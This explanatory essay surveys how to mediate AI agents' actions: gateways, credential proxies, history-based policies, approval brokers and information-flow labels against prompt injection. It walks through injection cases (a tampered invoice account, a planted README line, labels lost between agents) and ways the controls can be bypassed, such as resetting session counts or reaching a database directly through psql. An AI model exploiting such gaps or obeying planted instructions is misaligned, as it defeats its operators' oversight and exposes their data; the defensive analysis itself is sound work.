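A sandbox or a virtual machine limits where an agent's code runs, but an agent that manages real systems must still be able to change them. InfoQ's *Building a Least-Privilege AI Agent Gateway for Infrastructure Automation* gives the example of a standby region, a second set of servers that handles no traffic until the main set fails. An agent trying to cut costs might mistake those servers for unused capacity and shut them down, and the company would find out only when it needed them. Running the agent in a virtual machine wouldn't prevent this, because the agent would be sending the cloud provider a request that its owner had allowed.

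People who rely mainly on gateways and proxies argue that each request an agent sends to another system should be allowed or denied individually. The request names an operation and a target, so a rule can refer to production or deletion instead of file paths and network addresses. The component that decides can also hold the credentials, so the agent doesn't have to.

### One deletion through a gateway

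Suppose the developer has connected the staging database through MCP, with a gateway in front of it. The model calls `delete_records` with the table `events`, the environment `staging` and a cut-off date of 1 October 2025. A typical gateway would handle the call in this order:

1. It identifies the agent and the user from a signed token that came with the connection, and ignores anything the model wrote about who it is.
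2. It compares the arguments with the tool's schema, which lists the fields and their types. If the cut-off date is compulsory, a call without one stops here.
3. It sends the identities, the tool's name, the arguments and the time to a policy engine, which returns allow or deny.
4. If the answer is allow, it attaches a credential for the staging database.
5. It passes the call to the tool, which deletes the rows.
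6. It examines the reply, perhaps removing data this user may not see, and returns it to the harness.
7. It logs the request, the decision and the outcome. Refused calls go in the log too.

The gateway in the InfoQ article does much the same for infrastructure changes. It gives the agent one tool, `apply_infra`, which takes the path of a plan (a file describing the changes), a hash of the plan's contents and the target environment. The rules are in Open Policy Agent, an open-source policy engine, so a company can change them without changing the gateway's code. They allow a request only if the agent has access to that environment, the hash belongs to a registered plan, the file name does not end in `-destroy.plan`, and the time is within weekday office hours.

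The gateway puts an approved job in a queue. A short-lived program picks it up, creates a fresh namespace on a Kubernetes cluster, applies the plan and deletes the namespace, even if the job fails. For riskier changes, the article suggests that the gateway return "pending" until a person issues a signed approval through a system such as Slack or Jira.

The sample code also shows how a gateway can approve one thing and run another. The policy checks the plan's hash, but the runner's command applies whatever is in the `infra` folder without naming that plan. The article acknowledges that nothing ties the hash to the file the runner executes, and presents the code as an illustration of the pattern rather than a hardened product. The rule against destruction checks only the file name, so a destructive plan registered under another name would pass.

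Gateways became easier to build in July 2026. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), a new version of MCP requires each request to include its method and tool name in the HTTP headers. A gateway can now sort calls without reading their contents, though some component still has to check that the headers match the contents.

### Keeping the real key outside the sandbox

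In the fourth step, the gateway supplied a key that the agent never had. Sandboxing tools can do the same for programs the agent runs. Nono, for example, gives a tool a placeholder instead of the real credential. Help Net Security calls this placeholder a phantom credential.

The developer stores the real key outside the sandbox, for example in the operating system's keychain or a password manager. A program in the sandbox finds the placeholder where it would normally find the key, puts it in a request and sends the request to a proxy outside. The proxy checks that the destination is an approved one, fetches the real key and adds it to that request only:

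```
Leaving the sandbox:
  POST https://api.example.com/v1/reports
  Authorization: Bearer placeholder-4f7a

Leaving the proxy:
  POST https://api.example.com/v1/reports
  Authorization: Bearer (the real key)
```

The service replies to the proxy, which passes the answer back to the agent. If a planted instruction makes the agent print its environment variables and send them to an attacker, the attacker receives a placeholder that the service doesn't accept. Web traffic is normally encrypted, so the proxy must decrypt the request, change it and encrypt it again.

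Some versions don't need a placeholder. Cloudflare's *エージェントはサンドボックスGA搭載の個人所有のコンピューターの使用が可能に* (2026), the Japanese edition of a post about its Sandboxes product, shows a function of a few lines that the developer attaches to one host name. When a program in the sandbox sends that host a request without a key, the function copies the headers, adds a secret token and forwards the request.

Swapping text in a header works only for services that accept a key there. AWS requests must be signed using a secret key and the request's contents, so the network gateway in AWS's Strands Box signs them itself. PostgreSQL's usual login method never sends the password over the network, so a proxy that logged `psql` in would have to implement the database's login protocol.

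Credential injection prevents theft of the key but not misuse of it. While the session lasts, the agent can make any request that the proxy will complete. A key that can delete a whole database is therefore dangerous even behind a proxy, unless a rule limits how the agent uses it or the key's rights are narrowed.

### Short-lived tokens and the agent's identity

A scoped, short-lived token permits only certain operations on certain resources and soon expires, so an attacker who steals it can do little with it and has little time to use it. In Nono, the authority behind a tool call ends when the call does. The company also has to decide in whose name to issue the token.

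If an agent acts under its user's identity, the company's existing permissions apply to it. A clerk's agent can't open records that the clerk can't open, which is why Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend this arrangement for database queries. But the agent can also do everything else the clerk is allowed to do, and the database's log contains the clerk's name whether the clerk or the agent made a change.

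An agent with its own identity can have much less access than any employee. In the InfoQ policy, an agent called `deploy-bot` may change the development and staging environments but not production, while `sre-bot` may change all three. Staff can find each agent's actions in the logs and revoke its access without locking anybody out.

Giving an agent its own identity creates a problem when several people share the agent. If its account can read every patient's records, a nurse who is allowed to see only one ward's records could ask it about patients in other wards. This is another case of Hardy's confused deputy, which Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, list among the threats to their own agent runtime. They describe it as a model that might use a legitimate permission for the wrong person or purpose.

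AWS describes a similar gap in announcing TOLAP, its access control for individual records. An agent queries a clinical database to answer a question about a group of patients. Its identity allows it to call the query tool, its token has the right scope, and the gateway logs the call. Those checks establish that the agent may run a query, but not which patients' records the query may return.

For a shared agent, it is probably best to send both the agent's and the user's identities with each request and allow an action only if both have permission. The nurse's request would then reach only her ward's records, and only through operations the agent may perform. Every service along the way has to pass the identities on, which is easy to get wrong. AWS's gateway uses a workload access token to connect an agent's actions across services. AWS's *Temporal policies* warns that if a request passes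 through a component the customer has added, such as another company's gateway, that component must forward the token or AWS's history-based rules won't be enforced.

### Rules that depend on earlier actions

Many useful rules concern a sequence of actions. Cedar, a policy language that AWS released in 2023, evaluates each request on its own, so earlier actions don't affect the decision. That makes its rules easier to audit, but they can't express a running total or require one action to come before another. Dogwood, which AWS released in August 2026, keeps Cedar's rules and adds conditions about the agent's past actions.

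Strands Box, AWS's sandbox for Macs, applies Dogwood rules on the developer's own computer. Help Net Security describes four checkpoints. Two are interpreters that run the agent's shell commands and Python code, the third forwards its calls to MCP servers, and the fourth handles its network traffic. Each queries a local policy engine before it acts, and the engine blocks anything no rule permits. All four write to one event history, so a rule about network requests can depend on whether a Python script read a particular file earlier.

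The interpreters are used because an ordinary shell starts a program but doesn't monitor what the program does. An interpreter carries out a script's steps itself, so it can check each one with the policy engine first. AWS's Strands Shell works this way. According to Strands Agents' *Strands Shell Security Model*, it never starts another program, and it sends every file read, web request and credential use through one component that applies the policy.

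AWS released a similar tool, Rex, in May. Help Net Security's *AWS open sources Trusted Remote Execution to control what AI agents touch* (2026) explains that Rex runs scripts in a small language called Rhai, which can't access the machine by itself. Rex checks each file operation or network call against a Cedar policy before making the system call, and returns an error to the script if the policy doesn't allow the operation. Where possible, Rex keeps using the open file instead of looking up its path again, so an attacker can't swap the file between the check and the operation.

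If the agent hides a deletion in a script, an interpreter can check the deletion when the script reaches it, whereas checking the command would reveal only a file name. But a shell that never starts another program can't run `psql`, and Rex can't run the developer's existing shell scripts.

Marc Brooker of AWS suggests a rule for Strands Box that lets an agent run `git push`, which uploads code to a shared repository, only after the tests pass. A stricter version withdraws the permission when the agent changes a file afterwards:

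```
permit run_tests
permit edit_file
permit git_push
    if run_tests reported "passed" in the last 60 minutes
    and no edit_file has completed since that report
refuse everything else
```

Suppose the agent attempts five actions in a row:

| Action | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. `git_push` | Refuse | The history contains no test run |
| 2. `run_tests` | Allow | A rule permits it; the tests pass, and the history records the result |
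| 3. `git_push` | Allow | The tests passed, and nothing has changed since |
| 4. `edit_file` | Allow | A rule permits it; the history records the edit |
| 5. `git_push` | Refuse | The edit came after the last passing test |

The first and fifth requests could be identical to the third, so a rule that looked only at the current request would treat all three the same way. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* has a bank-transfer rule with this structure, in which a later event cancels an earlier confirmation.

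The fifth decision depends on the edit being in the history. Strands Box has a settings file, `box.toml`, in which the developer can grant the agent direct access to files. The operating system enforces the limits on those files, and reads and writes to them bypass the policy engine and are not recorded in its history. If the developer has granted direct access to the project folder, the fourth action leaves no record and the fifth succeeds. For the rule to work, she must not grant that access, so that the agent has to reach the folder through the interpreters.

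Timing can also defeat a history rule. In an example from AWS, a policy caps transfers at $5,000 and an agent sends three requests for $2,000 at the same moment. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is zero each time and the engine allows all three. If it adds up requests, including the current one, the third brings the total to $6,000 and the engine refuses it. InfoQ notes that the two rules differ by one word. The safer rule has the small drawback of counting transfers that the engine allowed but the bank then rejected.

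AgentCore, AWS's hosted service, keeps a separate history for each session, and the caller chooses the session's identifier, so a caller can reset every count by starting a new session. AWS says a limit based on these counts isn't a security control against a determined caller. A company that needs a hard limit should therefore issue the identifier from a component the agent doesn't control, or keep the count in the service itself. The conditions also cover at most the last 24 hours, which is too short for a monthly budget.

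Another drawback of Dogwood's extra power is that Cedar's tools for analysing a set of rules mathematically don't work on conditions about the past. The event log also becomes part of the boundary, so somebody has to authenticate the events, keep the timestamps accurate and prevent one customer's history from affecting decisions about another.

### Tying an approval to one change

*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) addresses the delay between approving an action and carrying it out. In its design, an approval service examines an agent's proposal and signs a certificate that states the exact operation, target and parameters. The agent presents the certificate to a broker, which is the only component on the agent's route that can obtain production credentials.

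Their example is an agent that wants to open port 443 in a firewall to a range of internal addresses. The approval service signs a certificate, but before the agent uses it, engineers take that part of the network out of service. The broker compares the current state with the state recorded at approval and refuses the action because they differ. A harness that relied only on the earlier approval would open the port anyway.

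The broker acts only if every one of these conditions is true:

```
the approval service's signature is valid
AND the request matches the certificate exactly
AND the certificate has not expired
AND the policy is the one in force at approval
AND nobody has revoked the certificate
AND the target has not changed since approval
AND nobody has used the certificate before
AND the platform or a proxy can enforce every limit in it
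```

The last condition is that the token, if necessary together with a compulsory proxy, can enforce the approved limits. For example, a cloud platform may be able to restrict a token to one firewall but not to one port, so a proxy would have to check the port. Without such a proxy, the broker refuses the request because the token would permit more than the approval service allowed. When all the conditions hold, the broker creates a short-lived credential for that one change, makes the change and signs a record of the result.

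A certificate works only once, even if the broker crashes. The broker reserves the certificate's number before it contacts the target system. After a crash, the broker treats the certificate as used and the agent must apply again, unless the broker can prove that it attempted no change. The broker also refuses requests when it can't reach the service that announces revocations.

He and Yu built a prototype and ran it on AWS and Kubernetes clusters. They measured the delay it added and how quickly revocations took effect, and tested it with deliberate network failures and crashes. Their guarantee requires that no agent or harness keep a standing key to production and that every production system refuse changes from identities outside the broker's control. The prototype can't create these conditions by itself. Emergency accounts for staff remain separate.

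The broker also doesn't check whether a change is wise, so if the approval service certifies the shutdown of a standby region, the broker will carry it out. The comparison with the approved state may also miss a very recent change, because cloud platforms can be slow to report their own state.

### Authority for agents that acquire new tools

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) addresses agents that change after deployment. An agent might install a package of instructions, write itself a new tool or start another agent. Many harnesses treat the list of tools as the list of permissions, so an agent that gains a tool may gain authority with it. In Zhang's runtime, a new tool lets the agent request more but gives it no new authority over existing files or services.

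Before each operation, the runtime checks that the agent holds a *capability*, a typed grant of particular rights over a particular resource, similar in spirit to Hardy's tokens. It also checks that the operation falls under the current task's ceiling, if the host has set one, and within the budget, and that a fixed policy or a person has approved it. These checks run in the function that accesses the resource, so the agent can't avoid them by calling a different tool. A child agent can receive only rights that its parent has.

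Under Zhang's rule, human approval is only one of these conditions and can't replace a missing capability. A user who approved an action by mistake could at most allow something that the agent's existing grants and the task's ceiling already covered. In Codex, by contrast, an approved command runs outside the sandbox.

To handle crashes, the runtime also saves a record of each intended action before contacting an outside service. If it crashes after sending a payment but before receiving a reply, it marks the outcome as unknown on restart instead of automatically resending the payment. It may then request a receipt if the service supports that.

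In Zhang's tests of the full runtime, all 33 tasks succeeded and passed the safety checks. He reports 0 out of 119 for both unauthorised effects and wrongful refusals. He then ran real models 42 times. All 12 runs of the main workflow were safe and successful. Of the other 30, which compared two ways of presenting tools to the model, 26 were fully correct.

Zhang describes these results as specific to the models and services he used, and the numbers are too small to draw much of a conclusion about a determined attacker. He doesn't claim to eliminate prompt injection, match a kernel's sandboxing or undo irreversible effects. The trusted computing base is also large, since it includes the runtime's managers, the Python interpreter, the storage system and the host's operating system. A local MCP server runs as ordinary code under the host's account, so the runtime can allow or block calls to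 it but can't confine what it does once called.

### More code to trust

All these designs put a lot of new software between the agent and its targets, and Brooker himself has this reservation about Strands Box. Strands Box's interpreters and protocol interceptors are complicated programs that process whatever the agent sends. Its network gateway also handles real keys, so a flaw there might expose credentials the agent was never supposed to have.

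AWS replies that it wrote this code in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors, and invested in testing, validation and fuzzing (feeding a program large amounts of malformed input to find crashes). Brooker adds that every way of isolating agents involves trade-offs.

The reply deals well with memory errors but less well with mistakes of interpretation. If an interceptor parses a request differently from the destination server, the policy engine approves one action and the server performs another. Rust does not prevent this. According to AWS's documentation, Strands Shell is "a mediation layer, not a hardened sandbox", and it runs in the same process as the developer's program.

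The size of the problem depends on how complex the gateway's input is. A gateway for `delete_records` parses a handful of typed fields. An interpreter for a whole shell has to handle syntax that has accumulated over decades, and it could get any feature wrong. The objection is therefore much stronger against Strands Box than against a gateway that offers a few narrow tools.

### Closing the way round

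Many harnesses have their own permission checks, but a check in one tool's code protects a resource only from access through that tool. Suppose a harness prompts the developer before every call to `delete_records`. If the agent also has a shell and can read the database settings, it can start `psql` and delete the same rows without triggering the prompt. Zhang makes the same criticism of confirmation prompts in general.

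*Metis* (Yu, 2026) describes a harness that sends built-in tools, plug-ins and MCP tools through one permission gate. The gate checks whether the agent is in planning mode before it checks stored permissions, so an old approval can't authorise a change during planning. When the model requests several actions together, the harness gets an answer to every permission question before it starts any of them.

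Yu tested the gate on ten cases across five ways of invoking a tool, and it returned the expected result every time. In another test, an agent started a child agent with a restricted set of tools. The gate blocked the child's forbidden action, and the child couldn't see any of five tools that might have helped it escape. When Yu removed both protections, the action went through and the tools reappeared.

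These tests show that the gate works in the cases Yu chose. Yu acknowledges that they don't cover a compromised machine or a tool that misreports its side effects. Metis also has a mode that skips most permission prompts. Some hard checks stay on in that mode, but if the optional classifier fails, Metis lets the action proceed.

Metis doesn't isolate processes either. After the gate allows a shell command, the program it starts can open files and connections without the gate checking them. Strands Box closes this gap by running the agent in an operating-system sandbox, so that, in Brooker's words, "the policy layer is the only way out of the box". In the design by He and Yu, production systems close the gap by accepting requests only from the broker.

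A sandbox covers only one machine, so it doesn't restrict an agent that somebody starts elsewhere with the same access. Locking the production systems covers agents wherever they run, but an agent can still get in through a single forgotten database that accepts an old password. A company with many agents and valuable servers has good reason to do both.

### Stopping the staging deletion before the database login

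In the staging task, a gateway can check the `delete_records` call after the harness sends it and before anything logs in to the database. If the model has left out the cut-off date, the gateway rejects the call and returns an error about the missing field to the harness. A firewall would let the same deletion through because it is going to the right server. The gateway also keeps its own record of which server "staging" means and has only the staging password for this agent, so a colleague's edit to the developer's settings file doesn't change which server the call reaches.

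A wrong date in the right format is harder to catch, because a call with 2026 instead of 2025 passes validation. A history rule could require the agent to count the matching rows first, using the same table and date, and could refuse the deletion if the count was above 50,000. The correct command matches 41,200 rows and would go ahead. The developer also has to block the direct route. If `psql` can still read the password and connect to the server, the agent can run the faulty command through it, bypassing the gateway.

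## The case for rules that follow the data

Suppose an agent calls `send_email` with a colleague's address and a page of text. A gateway can check that the agent may send mail and that the address is on a list. But those checks give the same result whether the user or a stranger's web page prompted the email, and whether the text is a lunch menu or unpublished accounts. Advocates of rules that follow the data argue that an action's danger depends on what influenced it and what data it carries, so the mediation layer should track both.

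Sandboxes have the same gap. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox allows outgoing mail, an injected instruction can still make the agent send secrets in a plausible email. The history-based rules in Strands Box can record that a script read a file, but they don't track where the file's contents go afterwards.

### Rules about combinations

The simplest rules of this kind need no labels. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) tells users never to let one agent combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Rittenhouse and Johnson give companies essentially the same advice. In both cases, the concern is that a planted instruction could make the agent send the private data out.

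The third capability is easy to overlook because loading an image or showing the user a link can be enough to leak data. A single tool can also supply all three capabilities. Willison's example is GitHub's MCP server, which could read public issues that anyone can file, read private code, and publish changes containing that code.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent no more than two of these properties within a session:

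- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it changes state or communicates externally

If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise the agent. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changes such as deleting a row. An email assistant could satisfy the rule by reading mail only from trusted senders, by having no access to the real inbox, or by sending mail to untrusted recipients only after a person has checked the draft. An agent can also change configuration partway through a session. For example, it could browse the web first and then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

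Willison, posting as simonw (2025), objected in *New prompt injection papers* that untrusted input combined with the power to change state can do harm even without private data. Meta's diagram had marked that combination as safe. Meta warns that the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges.

Both rules are also coarse. The agent in the staging task reads a README that an outsider may have edited, holds a database login and deletes rows, so Meta's rule requires supervision even if the README doesn't affect the deletion. A more precise rule has to distinguish between pieces of data within a session.

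### CaMeL and the changed bank account

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper. The system builds on Willison's 2023 Dual LLM pattern, which divides the work between a privileged model that can use tools but never reads untrusted text and a quarantined model that reads untrusted text but has no tools. CaMeL adds an interpreter that runs the privileged model's plan and tracks where every value came from.

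Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay the invoice that Northgate, a supplier, emailed this week. The privileged model receives that request and a description of the tools, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. Simplified, it might look like this:

```
mail    = find_email(sender="billing@northgate.example")
amount  = ask_quarantined("What amount is due?", mail)
account = ask_quarantined("Which account is to be paid?", mail)
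send_payment(recipient=account, amount=amount)
```

An attacker has got into Northgate's mailbox and added two lines to the invoice. One is an instruction for AI assistants to forward the user's last ten emails to an outside address. It fails because the program is already written without a forwarding step, and the model that reads the email can't add one.

The other line says that Northgate has changed banks and gives the attacker's account number. The quarantined model may well return that number, and the original Dual LLM pattern would let the payment go through. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) acknowledges this flaw in his design, which stops the attacker from choosing the steps but not from changing a value that one of them uses.

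CaMeL's interpreter labels every value with its source and who may read it. The label on `mail` marks it as coming from an email, and `account` inherits that label because the interpreter derived it from `mail`. Before running `send_payment`, the interpreter applies a policy, which might require the recipient to come from the user's request or a list of saved payees. Under that policy, the interpreter stops and asks the user, or refuses, because the account number came from an email.

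A better program would look up Northgate's account in the saved payees and take only the amount from the email. The payment would then go to the right company, but the attacker could still inflate the amount unless another rule limited it.

### What CaMeL costs in finished work

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that two injections succeeded in the paper's own tests on AgentDojo. In one, the user had asked the agent to follow payment instructions in a document, a case that CaMeL's threat model excludes. The other counted as a success only because the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word.

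Later tests by other researchers also found very few successful attacks, but the agents completed much less work. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports an adapted run of CaMeL in which none of AgentDojo's 629 attacks succeeded and CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own competing system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined 5,581 cases in which CaMeL stopped the attack but also failed the user's task. In 4,706 of them, the agent made at most two tool calls before ending with a message, so the attacks failed partly because the agent did so little.

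The label checks matter as much as the separation of the two models. In the LLMbda paper's rerun of CaMeL with its policies off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against the model MiMo-v2.5. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed a much smaller share of tasks.

The interpreter also becomes part of the trusted computing base. *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that Python is a poor language for the interpreter because features such as exceptions and dynamic typing make a program's data flows hard to analyse. It recommends a small, purpose-built language instead.

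### Agents that pass work to other agents

CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues built a system of three agents that each used CaMeL, with no label policies configured. An orchestrator took the user's request, a second agent queried a database of job applicants, and a third sent messages. The user asked the system to send a summary of the applicants to Julie on Slack, but the database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside email address.

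The first two agents followed their programs exactly. But the summary lost its untrusted label when the orchestrator put it into the sentence it sent to the messaging agent, and that agent treated the whole sentence as its user's request. Its privileged model therefore read the planted line and wrote a program with an extra step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

In multi-CaMeL, the repaired version, agents send instructions through one channel and values from tools, with their labels attached, through another. The receiving agent's privileged model reads only the instructions. On an extension of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The repair lowered the average success rate by only 0.2 percentage points, but an attacker who knows about the gap can target it. Peters-Gill and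 colleagues found that the repair reduced the number of completed tasks, though less with stronger models.

### FIDES and its two kinds of label

Microsoft's FIDES lets the model plan as it goes instead of writing the whole program first. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes two labels for each piece of data. The *integrity* label is either trusted or untrusted. The *confidentiality* label lists the people who may read the data.

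When the agent combines data, the label on the result keeps the restrictions from every source. A summary of one trusted and one untrusted email is untrusted. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read text that draws on both.

FIDES enforces two basic policies, which can apply separately or together:

1. A consequential action may go ahead only if trusted data alone influenced the decision to take it and the arguments it uses.
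2. Data may leave through a channel only if everyone who can read that channel may read the data.

The first policy can be looser for some tools. For example, an agent might have to choose a message's recipient based on trusted data but be allowed to include web search results in the body.

If the model read every tool result, one untrusted email would make its whole context untrusted and block most later actions. FIDES therefore stores any result with a stricter label in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the name to another tool or have a quarantined model process the contents.

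The agent sometimes needs information from the contents to choose its next step. For example, if the user asks it to create a calendar event for any meeting request in the inbox, it needs to find out whether there is one. The quarantined model can return a single yes or no, which FIDES labels as untrusted but limited to one bit. A policy can accept this result because an attacker can hardly fit an instruction into one bit, although a malicious email can still make the result wrong.

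On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against an agent with no defence, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none with them on. Every other agent with the policy checks on also had none, so FIDES's contribution is to let the agent complete more tasks under those checks. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without an attack.

| AgentDojo setting | No defence | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
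|---|---|---|---|
| Office suite | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Across the four settings, FIDES scores on average about 8 percentage points higher than an ordinary agent under the same checks, and 16 points higher with OpenAI's o1 model. With GPT-4o, it still scores only about 50%, compared with 84% for the agent with no defence.

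The zero is also easier to reach on a benchmark than in a company. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so their labels covered every place an attack could appear. A company has to guess which of its data an outsider could have written. But an attacker can't change a label by rewording the attack, a method that defeated many trained defences.

### Labels in the kernel

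FIDES and CaMeL follow data through tool calls. If the agent runs a script, neither can detect which files the script reads or where it sends them. Two systems from 2026 keep the data's labels in the Linux kernel, where a script's file accesses and connections are visible. Both use eBPF, which lets an administrator load small checking programs into a running kernel.

In *ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a model proposes one of three settings for each sensitive file or folder, and a person makes the final choice. The `allow` setting adds no restriction, `deny` blocks access, and `no_egress` lets a program read the file but cuts off its network access once it does. The kernel doesn't let the agent's code run until these settings are in place.

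The restriction then spreads to anything that might carry the data. Suppose a person has set `customers.csv` to `no_egress`, and two programs run within the task:

| Action | Result | What carries the restriction afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Program A connects to an outside server | Allowed | Nothing |
| A reads `customers.csv` | Allowed | A |
| A sends data over its open connection | Refused | A |
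| A writes `summary.txt` | Allowed | A and `summary.txt` |
| Program B reads `summary.txt` | Allowed | A, `summary.txt` and B |
| B tries to connect to the server | Refused | A, `summary.txt` and B |

The refusal in the third row requires checking every attempt to send, because A connected before it had read anything sensitive. The restriction also passes to any program that A starts, and through pipes and local sockets. Renaming the file doesn't remove the restriction, and an ordinary program can't clear it.

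Cui and colleagues ran 19 security tests 30 times each, and all 570 runs passed. They designed the tests around their own threat model, so the result mainly shows that the mechanism works as intended on the routes it covers. The mechanism doesn't protect files that nobody has listed or cover every way in which programs can exchange data.

ActPlane works similarly but has a much richer rule language. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a process that reads `.env`, a file that often holds passwords. The process acquires a label, which a later rule can match when the process tries to connect to an outside address. Rules can also cover the order of events, as in Strands Box. ActPlane can block an action, kill the process or only notify the agent. It also tells the agent why an action was refused, whereas an ordinary sandbox returns only an error.

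The agent can write rules for itself while it works, but it can't weaken rules loaded before it started. Only those earlier rules protect against a hijacked agent. Zheng and colleagues treat the agent's own rules as help for an agent that is trying to comply.

ActPlane was compared with FIDES and other controls on 190 recorded pieces of coding work, 114 of which broke a rule. ActPlane detected the violation and got the agent back into compliance in 86 cases, against 41 for FIDES. Most of the difference came from violations hidden in scripts or other files. In a separate test of 361 office and personal-assistant tasks, an agent without ActPlane did something unsafe in 106, and ActPlane prevented 78 of those. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it.

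These results only partly support the case for data labels. Of the 607 project rules that a model translated into ActPlane's language, 95 identified a file as a source of information to track. Many others dealt with a single command or the order of commands.

Zheng and colleagues measured a slowdown of 1.9% on replayed agent work and at most 8.4% when compiling the Linux kernel. Cui and colleagues found far larger slowdowns in programs that did little but open and read files. On a physical machine, ContractWarden slowed these programs by 36% to 62% and ActPlane by 137% to 179%. In a virtual machine, the slowdowns were about 12% to 13% and 33% to 61%, respectively. Zheng and colleagues' figures are probably closer to what a developer would notice, since agents mostly wait for their model.

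### When the next step depends on untrusted text

A user may want the agent to do what a document says. For example, one of AgentDojo's banking tasks is to read a bill and pay it as instructed. A policy of ignoring all instructions from outside documents would block this task as well as attacks. By Costa and colleagues' classification, the right steps depend on what the agent reads in 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, but only 5% of the office tasks.

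A flexible plan can also remove the protection. The LLMbda researchers turned off CaMeL's policies and asked it to read a file and follow the instructions in it precisely. The privileged model wrote a loop that read each instruction and called the matching tool. Although the model never saw the file's contents, its program let whoever wrote the file choose which tools to call.

Supporters have two main replies. The first is that CaMeL's program can include branches, so untrusted text can determine which of the privileged model's prewritten steps run, and FIDES can extract a yes or no from such text. Costa and colleagues left these constrained answers out of their AgentDojo tests, so the results don't show how much that method helps. The second, discussed in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), is that a person can approve exceptions. This is reasonable for a payment, but people tire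 of approving things, as Anthropic's trial showed.

*The LLMbda Calculus* notes that four systems fail on the same kind of task, in which a document directs a payment, and treats this as a limit of information-flow rules in general. That seems right, because if the user has told the agent to follow the bill's payment instructions, a label can show that the account number came from the bill but not whether the bill is genuine.

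### Labels that spread

Labels spread easily and are hard to remove safely. A model might read twenty documents and use one, but the system can't easily tell which one, so it gives the output the labels of all twenty. Researchers call this *label creep*. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that it can make an agent unusable unless labels can be removed safely and automatically.

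On a benchmark in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), FIDES raised a false alarm in 94 of 140 scenarios where the untrusted data had no effect on the action. A rival tool introduced in the same paper raised a false alarm in one of them.

Kernel labels can spread even faster because they apply to whole programs and files. ContractWarden marks a file as soon as a restricted program opens it for writing, whatever the program writes. If the agent's harness runs under the same rules and reads a restricted command's output through a pipe, the harness becomes restricted too. It then can't reach a hosted model, and the session stops. Keeping the harness outside the rules would avoid this, but then ContractWarden wouldn't stop it from sending the file's contents to the model's provider.

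*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) considers two remedies: splitting the agent's work into separate contexts and creating controlled ways to remove labels. ActPlane takes the first approach by letting an agent start a subprocess without the labels the agent has accumulated, except those from higher-authority rules. Cui and colleagues would leave label removal to a trusted component outside the task.

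*Sightline* (2026) instead estimates which inputs influenced a tool call and drops the labels of the others. With a small open model as the agent, it removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels, with misses in 3.9% of episodes. No attack got past the integrity policy in that test. This could make the approach far more practical, but it replaces a fixed rule with an estimate, and an attacker can look for cases where the estimate is wrong.

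### Harm along permitted routes

An action can pass every label check and still do damage. In the invoice example, an inflated amount goes to a legitimate supplier. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, a planted line makes the quarantined model produce an empty summary, which the agent then sends to the right person. They say that a stricter policy could require the text to come from trusted sources, but then the agent couldn't summarise outside email.

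Agents that operate a screen have a similar weakness. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts both designs to such agents and finds that an attacker can use a fake cookie banner to trick an agent into a harmful click. Extra models that checked the screen struggled to tell fake banners from real ones without disrupting ordinary tasks.

FIDES also deliberately allows some indirect leaks. For example, an agent might read a confidential report and post "done" to a public channel only if profits fell. The message contains nothing from the report, but anyone who knows the rule learns whether profits fell. Costa and colleagues chose not to block such flows because doing so would essentially forbid any public action after the agent had read something secret. In *Ghost in the Agent*, FIDES missed 23 of 40 cases in which data affected an action only indirectly.

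### The README in the staging task

Suppose the staging project's README contains the planted line about copying the `customers` table to an outside address. If the agent reads the whole file, its context becomes untrusted, and under FIDES's first policy the policy engine blocks the copy but also blocks the deletion the developer asked for.

The agent can avoid this by keeping the README in a variable. It needs only the name of the column that records a row's age, so a quarantined model can pick it from a fixed list of column names. A policy that accepts an answer this limited lets the deletion go ahead. The planted line could still make the quarantined model pick the wrong column, but it can't make the agent copy `customers`.

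The kernel rules need more care. If the developer marks her database settings file as `no_egress`, `psql` loses network access as soon as it reads the password, so it can't reach the staging server either. ContractWarden has no list of permitted destinations, but ActPlane can limit a rule to particular addresses, so an administrator could leave the staging server reachable and block the rest.

These labels don't help if the model leaves out the date condition by mistake. The faulty command is based only on the developer's request and contains no secret, so the policy engine allows it and the database deletes every row in `events`.

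## Does the boundary hold against a capable agent?

A sandbox, gateway or data label can each stop a bad deletion if it works as intended. People who build these controls disagree about how far to rely on that when a capable agent is trying to get around them.

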